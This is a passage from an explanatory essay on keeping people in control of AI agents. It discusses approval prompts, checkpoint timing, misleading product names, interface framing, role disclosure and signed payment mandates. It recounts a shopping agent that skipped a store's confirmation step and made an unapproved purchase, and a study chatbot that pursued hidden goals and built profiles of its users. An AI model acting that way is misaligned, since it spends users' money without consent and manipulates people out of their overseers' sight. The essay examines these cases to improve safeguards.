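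Even with the best design, participants approved about a quarter of unsafe requests and took twice as long as they did with an ordinary prompt. Few people would spend half a minute on every prompt if they saw dozens a day.

The software behind the consequence statement can also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking the actions it flagged reduced the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0% for one AI agent. The two tests used different cases, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a restriction can protect users better than a well-designed question when the rule is clear. Software can check a rule like "summary totals only", but someone would first have to decide whether "find the cheapest eggs" includes buying them.

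### Checking in the middle of a task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies the timing of prompts. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps in a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *k* steps without a mistake with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 90% per step, it gets through ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

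In a preliminary study, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people review the work of AI agents. Participants typically checked whether the result was right, looked for the first wrong step, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time this routine is expected to take. The placement balances the time spent checking correct work against the time lost when the agent builds on a mistake.

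In the study, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Almost all the benefit came from early errors, where the checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late.

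Every task in the main comparison contained an error, which favours frequent checking. With an agent that usually gets things right, most checks would only waste time. In the model, the agent can also redo anything it gets wrong. That works for a wrong item in a shopping cart, but not for a message sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Operator would have needed a check just before payment to save Fowler's money, even if it had already stopped for one halfway through its search.

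### Names and the form of the interface

A product's name can mislead users before they see any prompt. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on five driver-assistance systems, all of which required the driver to keep watching the road. The Institute told drivers the systems' names but not the makes of car. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist". Super Cruise was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving. Some drivers may have recognised Autopilot and answered from what they had heard about Teslas, so the result may partly reflect the name's reputation as well as its wording.

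Regulators have since objected to the name. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator closed an investigation into Autopilot crashes and wrote that the term suggests drivers are not in control. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was deceptive, and gave the company time to correct it before suspending its licence to sell cars. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and held it liable for about $243 million. The jury also heard evidence about the system's design and warnings, so the verdict does not show how much the name mattered.

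The form of an interface can affect expectations even when the name and content stay the same. In *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, Liu, Ma and Yao (2026) asked 345 students on an online business degree to choose noise-cancelling headphones. All saw the same products, presented as a list of search results, an AI-written summary or a simulated chatbot conversation. The students then ticked the roles they thought the system played, and the researchers sorted the students into three groups by their answers.

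Of the people who were shown the search results, 47.8% viewed the system mainly as a tool and 17.4% viewed it as an advisor. The advisor share rose to 21.7% for the AI summary and 31.3% for the chatbot. The wording on the screen changed the role people saw, although the system could do the same things in every version. No version could buy anything, so the experiment did not test whether a chat window makes people more or less likely to expect the system to buy something.

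Advisors can also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the user. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 140 people sort short news items into categories with help from an AI system. The system either recommended an answer, set out evidence for and against every option, or argued against the participant's first choice. When the system was right 90% of the time, people were most accurate with a recommendation. When it was right only 65% of the time, people followed fewer of its mistakes if they received evidence on every option than if they received a recommendation. An unreliable system may therefore serve its users better by giving them evidence and letting them weigh the options.

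### Systems that declare their role

Some researchers want AI systems to tell users which role the system is playing. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles publicity for a product launch. The agent questions the manager, sorts news coverage, helps draft messages to journalists and publishes posts on its own. Jang and Sundar call these roles Converser, Curator, Co-Author and Creator, and propose labelling each step with its role. A user who saw "Curator" might check the sources, and one who saw "Co-Author" might check whether a draft said what they meant. Jang and Sundar also propose that the agent show its planned steps before it starts.

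Jang and Sundar did not test this proposal on users. The labels describe how the system communicates, so users could not always tell from them whether a step can spend money or delete a file. Users could also start to ignore the labels if every step had one. Jang and Sundar observe that ChatGPT's agent mode already shows too many steps for users to review.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) come closer to a test in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* For a month, 22 adults talked to "Day", a companion chatbot that the researchers had given hidden conversational goals. In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed participants Day's strategies and the profiles it had built of them. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted once they could see the "puppet strings". Yun and colleagues therefore propose systems that can show their current initiative, memory and limits when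 the user wants to know.

Disclosure on demand suits an AI companion, because constant reminders might spoil the conversation. It suits a shopping agent less well, because a user who has mistaken the agent's role has no reason to ask about it. The agent could instead announce a change when it happens, for example by saying "I can now place orders", so that the user doesn't have to ask. Neither paper tested whether users would notice such an announcement, and none of the experiments on approval tested whether people remember if an agent is in plan or act mode.

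The software around the model should announce which role the system is in, because it can tie the announcement to a real change in what the agent can do. A model's own statements about its role are less dependable. For example, medical disclaimers had almost vanished from models' answers by 2025.

### Signed mandates for payments

Payment protocols instead record what the user authorised. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol, with more than 60 other organisations in September 2025. It relies on "mandates", statements that the user signs cryptographically so that others can detect any later change and use them as evidence of what the user agreed to. If the user is present when the agent shops, they sign a mandate for a particular cart, including the items and the price. They can also sign one in advance for the agent to buy something later, with conditions such as a price limit.

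If Instacart had required a signed cart, it would have rejected the egg order when Operator skipped its confirmation. Fowler would also have seen the real total, because his signature would have covered the price. This safeguard only works where shops require a signed cart. An agent can buy without one by using an ordinary checkout page with a saved card, as Operator did.

An advance mandate is weaker protection against a misunderstanding. Software could turn "find the cheapest eggs" into permission to buy a dozen for up to $40, and a user might sign it as readily as Yan's participants approved a lounge pass. The signed mandate would then count against the user. In a dispute over a bank transfer, for example, it could help the bank prove that the customer authorised the payment.

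Google's announcement explained how to create and check a mandate but reported no experiment on whether users understand what they sign. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants approved almost a third of unsafe requests even though they could see the original instruction and a full log. A signature would therefore be stronger evidence that a user saw a cart than that they checked it.
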